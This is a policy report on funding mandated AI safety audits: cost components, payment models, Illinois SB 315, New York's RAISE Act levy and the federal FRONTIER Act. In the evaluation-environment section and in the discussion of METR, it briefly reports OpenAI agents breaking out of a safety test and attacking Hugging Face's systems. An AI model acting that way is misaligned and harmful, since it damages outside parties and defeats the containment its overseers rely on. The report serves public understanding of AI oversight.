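# Who pays for mandated AI safety reviews: evaluation environments, compute and reviewer work

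## What a mandated AI safety review costs and who can be made to pay

A mandated AI safety review is a legally required outside examination of an AI developer or one of its models. Statutes call it an audit, assessment, evaluation or verification. Laws and bills in the United States and the European Union aim these reviews at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The reviewer needs staff, computing power and access to systems that the developer normally keeps secret, and legislators who require a review also have to decide who pays for all of this.

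They have few published examples to follow. Outside testing of frontier models developed voluntarily, under contracts that developers and reviewers negotiated in private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the public and regulators rarely see the terms.

### Checking a framework and testing a model

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which an outside reviewer checks only whether the company keeps the promises in its framework. The reviewer turns the promises into a list of controls, requests records and interviews staff. For example, if a framework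 promises that no model goes on sale until a named executive has approved the test results, the reviewer looks for the approval, its date and the results the executive saw.

A company with a weak framework can pass such a check, because judging whether the framework is good enough is a separate task, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. Vague promises also make the check more expensive, because the reviewer must spend time working out what would count as keeping them.

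The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, distinguishes several kinds of hands-on testing. A reviewer can repeat the developer's tests to see whether the results hold, apply methods of its own, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would. All of these require access to the model and time to run it. Reading documents takes less work but cannot catch a fault that appears only when the test runs.

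Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, since a model's good behavior in a test is little evidence of how the company guards it or what else the company runs internally. They grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, a small team spends a few weeks testing one system and accepts most of the company's statements. The second level takes months and adds decision records, wider interviews and repeats of some internal tests. The third level takes years, and the fourth uses continuous checks meant to catch deliberate deception. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that the shortest audits cost about $300,000 and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year.

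### What makes up the cost

A mandated review has eight costs: access to the model, other computing, evaluation environments, the reviewer's labour, the developer's own staff time, security, insurance and the regulator's overhead.

A reviewer usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets software send the model text and receive its answers. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and often give reviewers API credits, which are prepaid or donated use. The cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, which in turn depends on how many tasks the reviewer sets, how long each one runs and how often it is repeated. The cost also depends on the software that lets the model act as an agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites a comparison in which identical tasks cost 33 times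 as much under one agent set-up as under another. Running a task eight times gives a much better idea of how reliably an agent performs, but costs roughly eight times as much as running it once.

A payer who caps computing to save money can make a model look less dangerous than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reports experiments that gave agents increasingly large token budgets. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity set. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated length of cyber task that the leading models could reliably complete from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

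Single runs can still be cheap. AISI put the average at around $10 under a limit of 50 million tokens. The expense comes from the number of runs and from the hardest tasks, where small gains take exponentially larger budgets. Money also doesn't always buy access. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), by the news site Axios, testers said they often share one API connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

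Some tests also need rented processors. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent spends 24 hours on each of 75 machine-learning competitions, so one pass takes 1,800 hours of processor time, in addition to the cost of tokens.

An evaluation environment is the software, simulated networks, test tasks and secure facilities in which a reviewer tests a model. Making it realistic is expensive, and so is writing harder tasks as models master the old ones. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market. The environment must also contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Brundage and colleagues add that the environment should keep the developer out, so that the company cannot train its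 next model on the questions.

Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers' fees usually rise with the hours they work. Reviewers need more hours when the relevant information is scattered across many of the developer's teams. Hourly rates are also likely to rise because qualified reviewers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people specialize in frontier safety evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum reports a shortage of experts who know both how to draw out a model's abilities and a field such as biology.

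The reviewer's invoice doesn't include the developer's own staff time. Senior managers negotiate the terms, engineers sit for interviews, and lawyers check what information the company shares. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can reduce this time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by running an internal check first.

Reviewers need more security when they see more sensitive material. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that it has an outside security certification, uses consultants, and keeps most staff away from data on unreleased models. After two incidents in 2026, it hired a security lead and expanded its consultants' work. In the first incident, in March, attackers took a key to public models and ran up usage worth about $600,000 over three weeks. Donated computing saves a reviewer money, but it also removes an ordinary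 check on waste. METR's credits were free, and it lists this among the reasons it failed to notice the usage, since an organisation that pays nothing for tokens has no natural spending ceiling.

Insurance is the least documented cost of a review. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors have far less capital than the developers they examine and could face liability far larger than their fees, for instance if a company sues over a critical finding that lowers its share price. Premiums would presumably depend on the size of the possible claim, so even a small review of a very large company could be expensive to insure. A legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith would reduce this risk. Without one, some reviewers may decline to examine the riskiest systems, which most need review.

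Finally, a public body has to approve reviewers, set standards, read reports and settle disputes. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in other high-risk industries and estimates, as a first approximation, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. The estimate assumes that public staff carry out some of the most sensitive model tests themselves, so a body that only supervises private reviewers could be smaller.

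### Fixed and variable cost

Variable costs, such as tokens, processor time and most labour, grow with each extra test, model or hour. Fixed costs stay the same however much reviewing takes place. Evaluation environments, security certifications and much of the legal preparation are nearly fixed. If an environment costs F to build and each review that uses it costs a further v, then n reviews cost F/n + v each. With invented figures of $2 million for F and $200,000 for v, a single review would cost $2.2 million, while ten would cost $400,000 each.

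Reviewers who use the same environment for several developers therefore save everyone money. But if a payment rule covers only the hours and tokens used for the current job, the reviewer has to fund F from another source.

Developers also have fixed costs of their own, which sharing does not reduce. Homewood and colleagues warn that some costs of a review stay the same whatever its scope, so smaller companies may be unable to afford one. A $1 million review costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. A law that exempts developers below a certain revenue spares those least able to pay, but it leaves their models unexamined.

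### Five payment routes

Money can reach a reviewer in five main ways.

- The developer hires and pays the reviewer. This needs no public money and charges the company whose product creates the risk. It also makes that company the reviewer's customer, and a reviewer who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient.
- The state assigns the reviewer and the developer pays. The developer can no longer shop for a lenient reviewer. It cannot shop for a cheaper one either, so somebody has to judge whether the fee is reasonable.
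- A levy, meaning a compulsory charge on a class of companies, fills a central pool that pays reviewers. No reviewer depends on a single developer's goodwill, but whoever runs the pool gains great influence, and the companies that fund it will want a say.
- Taxpayers pay. Reviewers then owe the industry nothing, and the arrangement suits tests that involve state secrets. The public carries a cost that private companies created, and a new government can cut the budget.
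- Donors pay, or reviewers absorb the cost themselves. This can start at once and without a statute. It lasts only as long as the donors' interest or the reviewers' reserves.

The case against direct payment rests mostly on experience outside AI. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits would become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They insist on banning contingent fees, which depend on the findings, but think a ban is not enough because a reviewer can still hope for repeat business. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which each developer would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. The fund would select the assessors as well as pay them. Contributions would be voluntary, which leaves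 open what happens when a developer declines to join. A levy would address this by making payment compulsory.

Philanthropy has provided much of the funding so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a larger system. The funding is also concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations that developers cite in their published model reports and found that a small set of funders repeatedly supported the outside ones. Reviewers funded by donors still depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

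The funding routes can be combined, and Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public budget and industry fees. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers and business customers as possible payers, but they don't choose a model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. However, a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested one of them directly.

### Who is billed and who finally bears the cost

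Whoever is billed for a review may not bear its cost. A developer can recover the fee from its customers by raising prices, or its owners can accept a lower profit. How much the developer can pass on depends largely on competition. A charge on every developer is easier to pass on than a charge on a single company whose customers can switch to a rival.

Donated computing makes it even harder to tell what a review costs and who pays. When METR (2026) investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, it took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. OpenAI bore the cost of the computing, which may have been less than the list price, and METR had to pay for its researchers' time from other funds.

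### Four powers and four questions

In a commercial contract, the client chooses the reviewer, pays, sets the scope and receives the report. A law can assign these roles separately. For example, a regulator might choose the reviewer and bill the developer, while the statute sets the scope and the report goes to the regulator, with a summary for the public.

Separating the powers to appoint the reviewer, pay for the review, set its scope and decide who receives the report changes how each party behaves. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by independence and gives its top grade only to those appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. A reviewer assigned by the state but paid by the developer meets only the first of those conditions. Scope matters as much, because whoever sets it also sets most of the variable cost. A developer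 that sets the scope can keep the reviewer away from its most troubling systems. If the reviewer sets the scope and the developer pays, the developer's bill has no limit. A reviewer who may deliver the report only to the company has no way to warn anyone else.

Four questions show how any particular regime has divided these powers and where the money goes:

1. Who chooses the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
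3. What does the payment cover? "The cost of the audit" could mean the reviewer's hours alone, or it could include API credits, a share of the evaluation environment, security and insurance.
4. Who can dispute the amount? A developer with no means of challenge may face an inflated bill, while one that can withhold payment during a dispute can starve a review it dislikes.

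## Illinois and New York: developers hire the auditor and fund the state office

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Under the Act, each large developer hires and pays its own auditor, and large developers together pay a levy that covers the state's costs. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar levy but does not require audits.

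### Which developers need an audit

Illinois requires a developer to be audited if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes the first training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. A small laboratory that trains such a model therefore needs an audit if it belongs to a large company. A start-up that trains one with investors' money and sells little does not, but it must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

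The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay the levy from January 1, 2027. Developers will therefore fund the state's work for a year before any auditor has to begin.

Ninety days is a short time to find a qualified auditor because few people specialize in the field. The law firm Cooley's guide for companies, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), recommends preparing well before the first audit.

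### What the auditor checks and who sees the report

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident, such as an AI-run cyberattack, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

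Most of this is what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but the legislature set no minimum level of safety. The Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The audit therefore need not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which come under other sections. The narrower scope should make it cheaper.

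The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the rules and the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. The lead auditor signs the report.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a broad summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or national security, and must describe and justify them. Officials who ask for access are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

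### The rules on the auditor's pay

The developer "shall annually retain a third party", so it chooses its own auditor. No state body licenses, approves or assigns auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

A developer "may compensate" the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on what the audit finds. It would be illegal to offer a bonus for a clean report or to pay the auditor only if it found no deviations. Fixed fees, hourly rates and payment on delivery remain legal, and the Act sets no minimum or maximum fee. An auditor could charge nothing and rely on donations.

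The auditor can still hope to win next year's contract. The Act does not require developers to change auditors every few years, a rule that could have reduced that hope.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. Other cases are harder because the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", such as when an audit firm earns far more from selling the developer consulting services than from the audit.

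Donated API credits are also a hard case. If unused credits count as a financial interest, an evaluator that holds them may be unable to audit the company that donated them. If they don't count, a developer can support a friendly auditor with free computing, as long as the gift does not depend on the findings. For individual members of the audit team, the Act requires only that the report disclose their conflicts.

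The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. These precautions protect secrets but slow the auditor down. The developer pays for the extra time if the contract is hourly, but a fixed fee leaves the auditor to bear the cost and gives it a reason to read less.

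### No provision for computing or test environments

The Act does not give the auditor any compute, API credits or evaluation environments. An auditor could argue that the model itself is among the materials it needs, but the provision's examples concern documents. Even if the auditor won that argument, it would still have to settle who pays for the tokens.

This hardly matters for much of the audit, because the auditor can check many of a framework's promises from records. Compliance with the ban on false statements is harder to check. If a developer reports that its model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company's records can show whether the statement matches its own test results, but only a new test can show whether those results are right. Since the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an auditor could decide that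 the records are enough, which would also cost less than a new test.

An auditor that wants to run tests can ask the developer to supply the compute under the contract, or it can add the cost to its fee. If it raises its fee, a rival that plans no tests can offer a lower price, and the developer is free to accept it. An auditor also has no guarantee of recovering the cost of an evaluation environment it could reuse for several developers.

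The Act also requires a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The bans on contingent fees and financial interests do not apply to these evaluators, because they are not the Act's auditors.

A developer that fails to get an audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues, the maximum penalty gives a company enough financial reason to buy a short audit, but perhaps not a deep one.

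### The levy and the New York office

Illinois charges each large developer "its pro rata share of the cost of administration of this Act". The agency estimates the cost for the current year and adds any deficit from earlier years. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same two thresholds as the Illinois law. It directs New York's Department of Financial Services to charge large developers pro rata for the operating expenses of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Indirect costs would normally include rent, computer systems and part of the department's management.

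This money pays for the public employees who collect disclosure statements, read incident reports and risk summaries, and write an annual report. None of it pays for a mandated review. In Illinois, these employees will also receive the audit reports. Civil penalties that the attorney general wins in court do not reduce the Illinois levy, because they go into a separate fund.

New York's levy came with amendments that narrowed the original law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul considered the original obligations broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027, and an office within the department will administer them.

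The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, became its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT has since opened registration (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), and large developers must register by January 1. In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The act does not specify whether the levy can also pay for that unit.

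Neither legislature specified what the "pro rata" shares should be proportional to. They could depend on each developer's revenue, training compute or number of frontier models, or every company could pay the same amount. Neither law contains a cap, and neither state appears to have published a budget or a rule for dividing the cost. DIGIT can set the formula in New York because the RAISE Act authorizes it to make rules.

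The department has charged an industry for its supervision before. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes its proposal to bill holders of the state's cryptocurrency licence. The department did not indicate how much the companies would owe, which would depend on its total spending on oversight. A company that did not pay within 30 days could face late fees or lose its licence. AI developers could likewise have a legal duty to pay and no way to predict the bill.

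### How five companies might share a bill

Suppose an office has 20 employees and spends $250,000 a year on each, including overheads. Its total annual cost, T, is $5 million. If the state divides the bill in proportion to revenue, a company with revenue r pays T × r/R, where R is the combined revenue of all the companies that pay. The table uses five invented companies with a combined revenue of $400 billion.

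| Company | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $1 million | $3.75 million | none |
| B | $60 billion | $1 million | $750,000 | $3 million |
| C | $30 billion | $1 million | $375,000 | $1.5 million |
| D | $9 billion | $1 million | $112,500 | $450,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $1 million | $12,500 | $50,000 |

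Equal shares are hardest on the smallest company, E, which would pay 0.1% of its revenue, about 300 times A's rate. Splitting the budget in proportion to revenue would remove this difference, but the office would depend on A for three quarters of its budget. If A left, every other company's bill would quadruple, although the office would do no more work for any of them. With equal shares, if any one company left, the others' bills would rise by a quarter, to $1.25 million.

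If a company that paid a fraction s of the total leaves and the office's costs do not fall, every other company's bill is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). The increase is large when one company pays most of the total, which is likely under any formula based on size when few companies pay the levy. In practice, the office would save a little when a company left. If $4 million of its costs were fixed and each company added $200,000, the four remaining companies would share $4.8 million, or $1.2 million each under equal shares.

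The Illinois rule on deficits adds to the risk. Suppose the agency estimates its first-year costs at $5 million but spends $6 million, and A then leaves. If the agency expects to spend $5 million in the second year, it must collect $6 million from the four remaining companies. With equal shares, each pays $1.5 million, including $250,000 for the first year's deficit. If a new company joins them, the five pay $1.2 million each, and $200,000 of the newcomer's payment covers a year in which it owed nothing. The Act has no matching rule for surpluses, and it makes the fees nonrefundable "unless otherwise indicated".

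A company is unlikely to leave either state just to avoid the levy. Neither law allows a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying, so A would have to give up its customers there to save $3.75 million. A company could more plausibly stop paying because its revenue had fallen below $500 million. Companies might also merge. If B and C merged under equal shares, they would owe one share between them and the other companies would pay more. If the levy were divided by revenue, the merger would not change what the other companies pay.

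### Who can dispute the amount

An Illinois developer can protect itself from an inflated bill by negotiating its auditor's fee or hiring a cheaper auditor. The Act provides no test of whether a fee is reasonable, and the state has no part in setting it. These arrangements do little to protect the auditor. The developer is not allowed to withhold payment because it dislikes the findings, but it could still dispute the hours or the quality of the work. The auditor would then have to rely on its contract, and it may also want the developer to hire it again.

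A developer has less power over the levy. Both laws require notice and a hearing before officials can penalize a company for failing to pay, but neither lets a developer contest the amount before it is due. A developer that refuses to pay to get a hearing also risks losing its right to operate frontier models in the state. It could presumably pay first and then challenge the bill in court under general administrative law.

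| Question | The Illinois audit | The levies in Illinois and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | Nobody, since the levies pay for state employees; New York requires no audit |
| Who pays? | The developer | All large frontier developers, by a formula that neither law defines |
| What does the payment cover? | Whatever the contract includes | The state's costs of administering the law |
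| Who can dispute the amount? | The developer and the auditor, under their contract | A developer that officials want to penalize for not paying gets a hearing |

### Objections and replies

People arguing over the two laws have focused on whether states should regulate AI at all, and have offered few figures for what the audits or levies would cost. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would harm American innovation and that the strictest states should not set national policy. President Donald Trump had already ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility". According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker told reporters that without rules a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people".

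Complying with several state laws costs more if the laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonized and expects them to work as a single national standard. If so, a developer can write one framework for all three states, but it will still pay two levies and an auditor. To avoid duplicate audits, Illinois lets its agency accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent audit requirements. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, contains a similar audit clause.

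At least one large developer has accepted this approach. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that the company's policy work now centers on passing a series of similar state laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the Illinois bill, told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". An outside auditor changes that, although in Illinois the company still writes the framework and chooses the auditor.

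Cooley warns developers that an audit report could show regulators where to look and give opponents evidence for a lawsuit. It recommends that companies consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Cooley sells this kind of advice, but the risk is real because a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that skips the audit. Legal preparation could therefore become a substantial part of the cost, and the risk gives developers another reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously. However, Cooley also expects a good audit to reduce the risk of official inquiries and to find weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit.

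Analysts also disagree about how much a state should require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favors mandatory transparency as the starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audit partly avoids this problem because it checks each company against a framework that the company can update. But the audit still has a minimum cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 for the shortest audits, which would be 0.06% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The burden of fixed review costs on smaller firms was also a central complaint about financial audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

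StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to add independent audits by state-licensed auditors to New York's requirements. If DIGIT licensed the auditors, the levy would presumably have to cover that work too, and developers could end up paying for both the audits and the licensing.

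## The FRONTIER Act: licensed reviewers paid by the companies they assess

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would extend the Illinois payment rule to the whole country. FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a second reviewer, a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, but each developer would choose its own IVO.

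Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In early September, it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it that month, according to Kelley (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If both houses have not passed the bill when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

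### Who needs an audit and who needs an IVO

The bill applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it classifies them by revenue and AI development spending. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both tests include affiliates.

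Illinois's threshold is based only on revenue, at $500 million in a single year. The federal revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, so it would cover a start-up that spends its investors' money on training and sells little. For a company just above that threshold, the shortest audit in the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, at $300,000, would cost about 1.8% of average annual revenue. It would cost less than 0.1% of average annual spending on AI, which is a better guide to what such a company can afford. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them.

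Every large developer would hire a third party once a year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also need an IVO to review whether its framework and practices are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An IVO must report at least every six months and can report more often. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must file another report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

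This arrangement is closer to permanent supervision than to a yearly inspection. It resembles the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues expect to cost several million dollars a year. A very large developer would have good reason to pay that much, because the penalty for going without an IVO is up to $1 million a day. By comparison, the largest penalty in Illinois for a repeated violation is $3 million.

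### The ban on contingent fees

Section 4(c) of the bill applies the Illinois payment rule to the compliance audit, in nearly the same words. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest" either.

As in Illinois, the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again. Suppose the developer's future business is worth $5 million in profit to the auditor, and a critical report would cut the chance of keeping that business from 90% to 50%. The critical report would then cost the auditor $2 million on average, even though no payment depends on the result. The Gujarat experiment measured the effect of this kind of pressure on pollution auditors.

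A developer can also agree to a fee too low to pay for a thorough audit, or offer the lead auditor a job a year later, without breaking the ban. A regulator would struggle to prove that either was meant to influence the findings.

The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason not to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that loses its licence loses all its clients. In the example above, an IVO with one client gains about $2 million by being lenient and risks $5 million, so leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 40%. With five such clients, the IVO risks $25 million, and leniency is unprofitable if the chance is above 8%. Few companies are likely to be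 "very large", so many IVOs may have only one or two clients of that size. The ordinary compliance auditor needs no licence, so it does not face this risk.

### What Section 5 leaves out

Section 5, which creates the IVO system, has no clause on payment. A developer must "retain" an IVO, which normally means hiring and paying one. The bans on contingent fees and financial interests are in Section 4(c) and apply to the compliance audit. Read literally, the bill would let a developer promise its IVO a bonus for a favorable report.

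The Under Secretary could close this gap through the regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest that Section 3(c) requires. Under them, each IVO would have to report its funding sources and how it earns revenue, and check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. To get a licence, an applicant must show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That test is awkward for an organisation whose main customers will be AI companies. If the Under Secretary counted ordinary fees as dependence, no IVO that developers pay could qualify. A more workable rule might limit the share of an IVO's income that comes from one developer, which the Under Secretary could enforce using the funding reports.

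The bill also does not say who pays for computing. An IVO is entitled to "timely access upon request" to the developer's staff, records and systems, which is broader than the right to "materials" in Illinois. An IVO could use this to insist on testing a model. The developer could then provide the tokens free, charge the list price or limit how many the IVO can use. A low limit can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do, as AISI's experiments showed. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access, so officials would at least learn of it.

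The bill is least clear about who pays for ad hoc assessments, which the Under Secretary can order at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check another assessment's findings. The Under Secretary can order the developer to "obtain" an assessment, which the developer would presumably pay for, or can directly order "a licensed IVO" to do one. The bill does not require this to be the IVO that the developer already employs, so the Under Secretary could send a second IVO to repeat the first one's work. That would be the only case in the bill in which the government picks the reviewer. The second IVO would have no contract with the developer and no stated right to payment from anyone.

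Even the developer's regular IVO could lose money on such an order. Suppose the IVO charges a fixed $4 million a year and expects to spend $3 million on two reports. An ad hoc assessment that costs $1.2 million would turn its $1 million profit into a $200,000 loss. Under a fixed fee, the IVO would also bear the cost of reopening one of its own favorable findings. If it charged by the hour, the developer would pay for all the extra work, and the IVO would profit from reporting more often than necessary. Under the bill, the developer can challenge the frequency or the price only by negotiating its contract or moving to another IVO. The bill also doesn't bar the developer from dropping an IVO after a critical report.

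| Question | Compliance audit | IVO assessment | Ad hoc assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, or the Under Secretary if the order goes to an IVO |
| Who pays? | The developer | Not stated; presumably the developer | Not stated |
| What does the payment cover? | Whatever the contract includes | Whatever the contract includes | Not stated |
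| Who can dispute the amount? | The parties, under their contract | The parties, under their contract | Nobody, if there is no contract |

### The registration fee and the cost of the new office

Section 4(k) requires large developers to register each year and pay a fee. The fees must cover the cost of "administering this subsection", which deals only with registration, so they would pay for a list of companies, their owners and their contact details. The levies in Illinois and New York are much broader and cover the cost of administering the whole law. A company that pays the federal fee late risks a penalty of $10,000 a day.

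The office would have many duties besides keeping a list. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes the Under Secretary's duties, which include setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, writing the licensing rules and reviewing the thresholds. The office would also have to read every incident report that a developer files. The bill authorizes no money for this work, so taxpayers would have to fund it through the ordinary federal budget. If Congress provided too little, licensing would slow down. That would delay the IVO requirement, because very large developers do not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client.

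States could lose their own funding arrangements before the federal audit duty begins. The bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as auditing, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A developer might then pay for one compliance audit under a single set of rules. But the federal audit duty would begin a year after the bill became law, while the ban on state rules has no such delay. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. It also asks the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

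### Attracting enough reviewers

An IVO would have heavy costs before it earned anything. Its licence application must set out the tests, technologies and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find every element of this plan adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. An IVO would face the same problem, and the bill offers no grants to help solve it.

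When IVOs have few clients, competition between them makes these fixed costs harder to recover. Suppose each IVO spends $5 million a year on methods and evaluation environments, plus $2 million per assessment. The average cost per developer would be $3 million if one IVO assessed five developers, but $7 million if five IVOs assessed one each. A single IVO would be cheaper to run, but developers facing penalties of $1 million a day would have little power to refuse its price. Section 5 allows IVOs to subcontract specialized work, which could lower the cost of entry because several could hire the same biology laboratory.

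The bill also tries to attract reviewers by protecting them from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, victims generally cannot sue the IVO under federal or state law. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that definition, an IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance cannot have committed willful misconduct.

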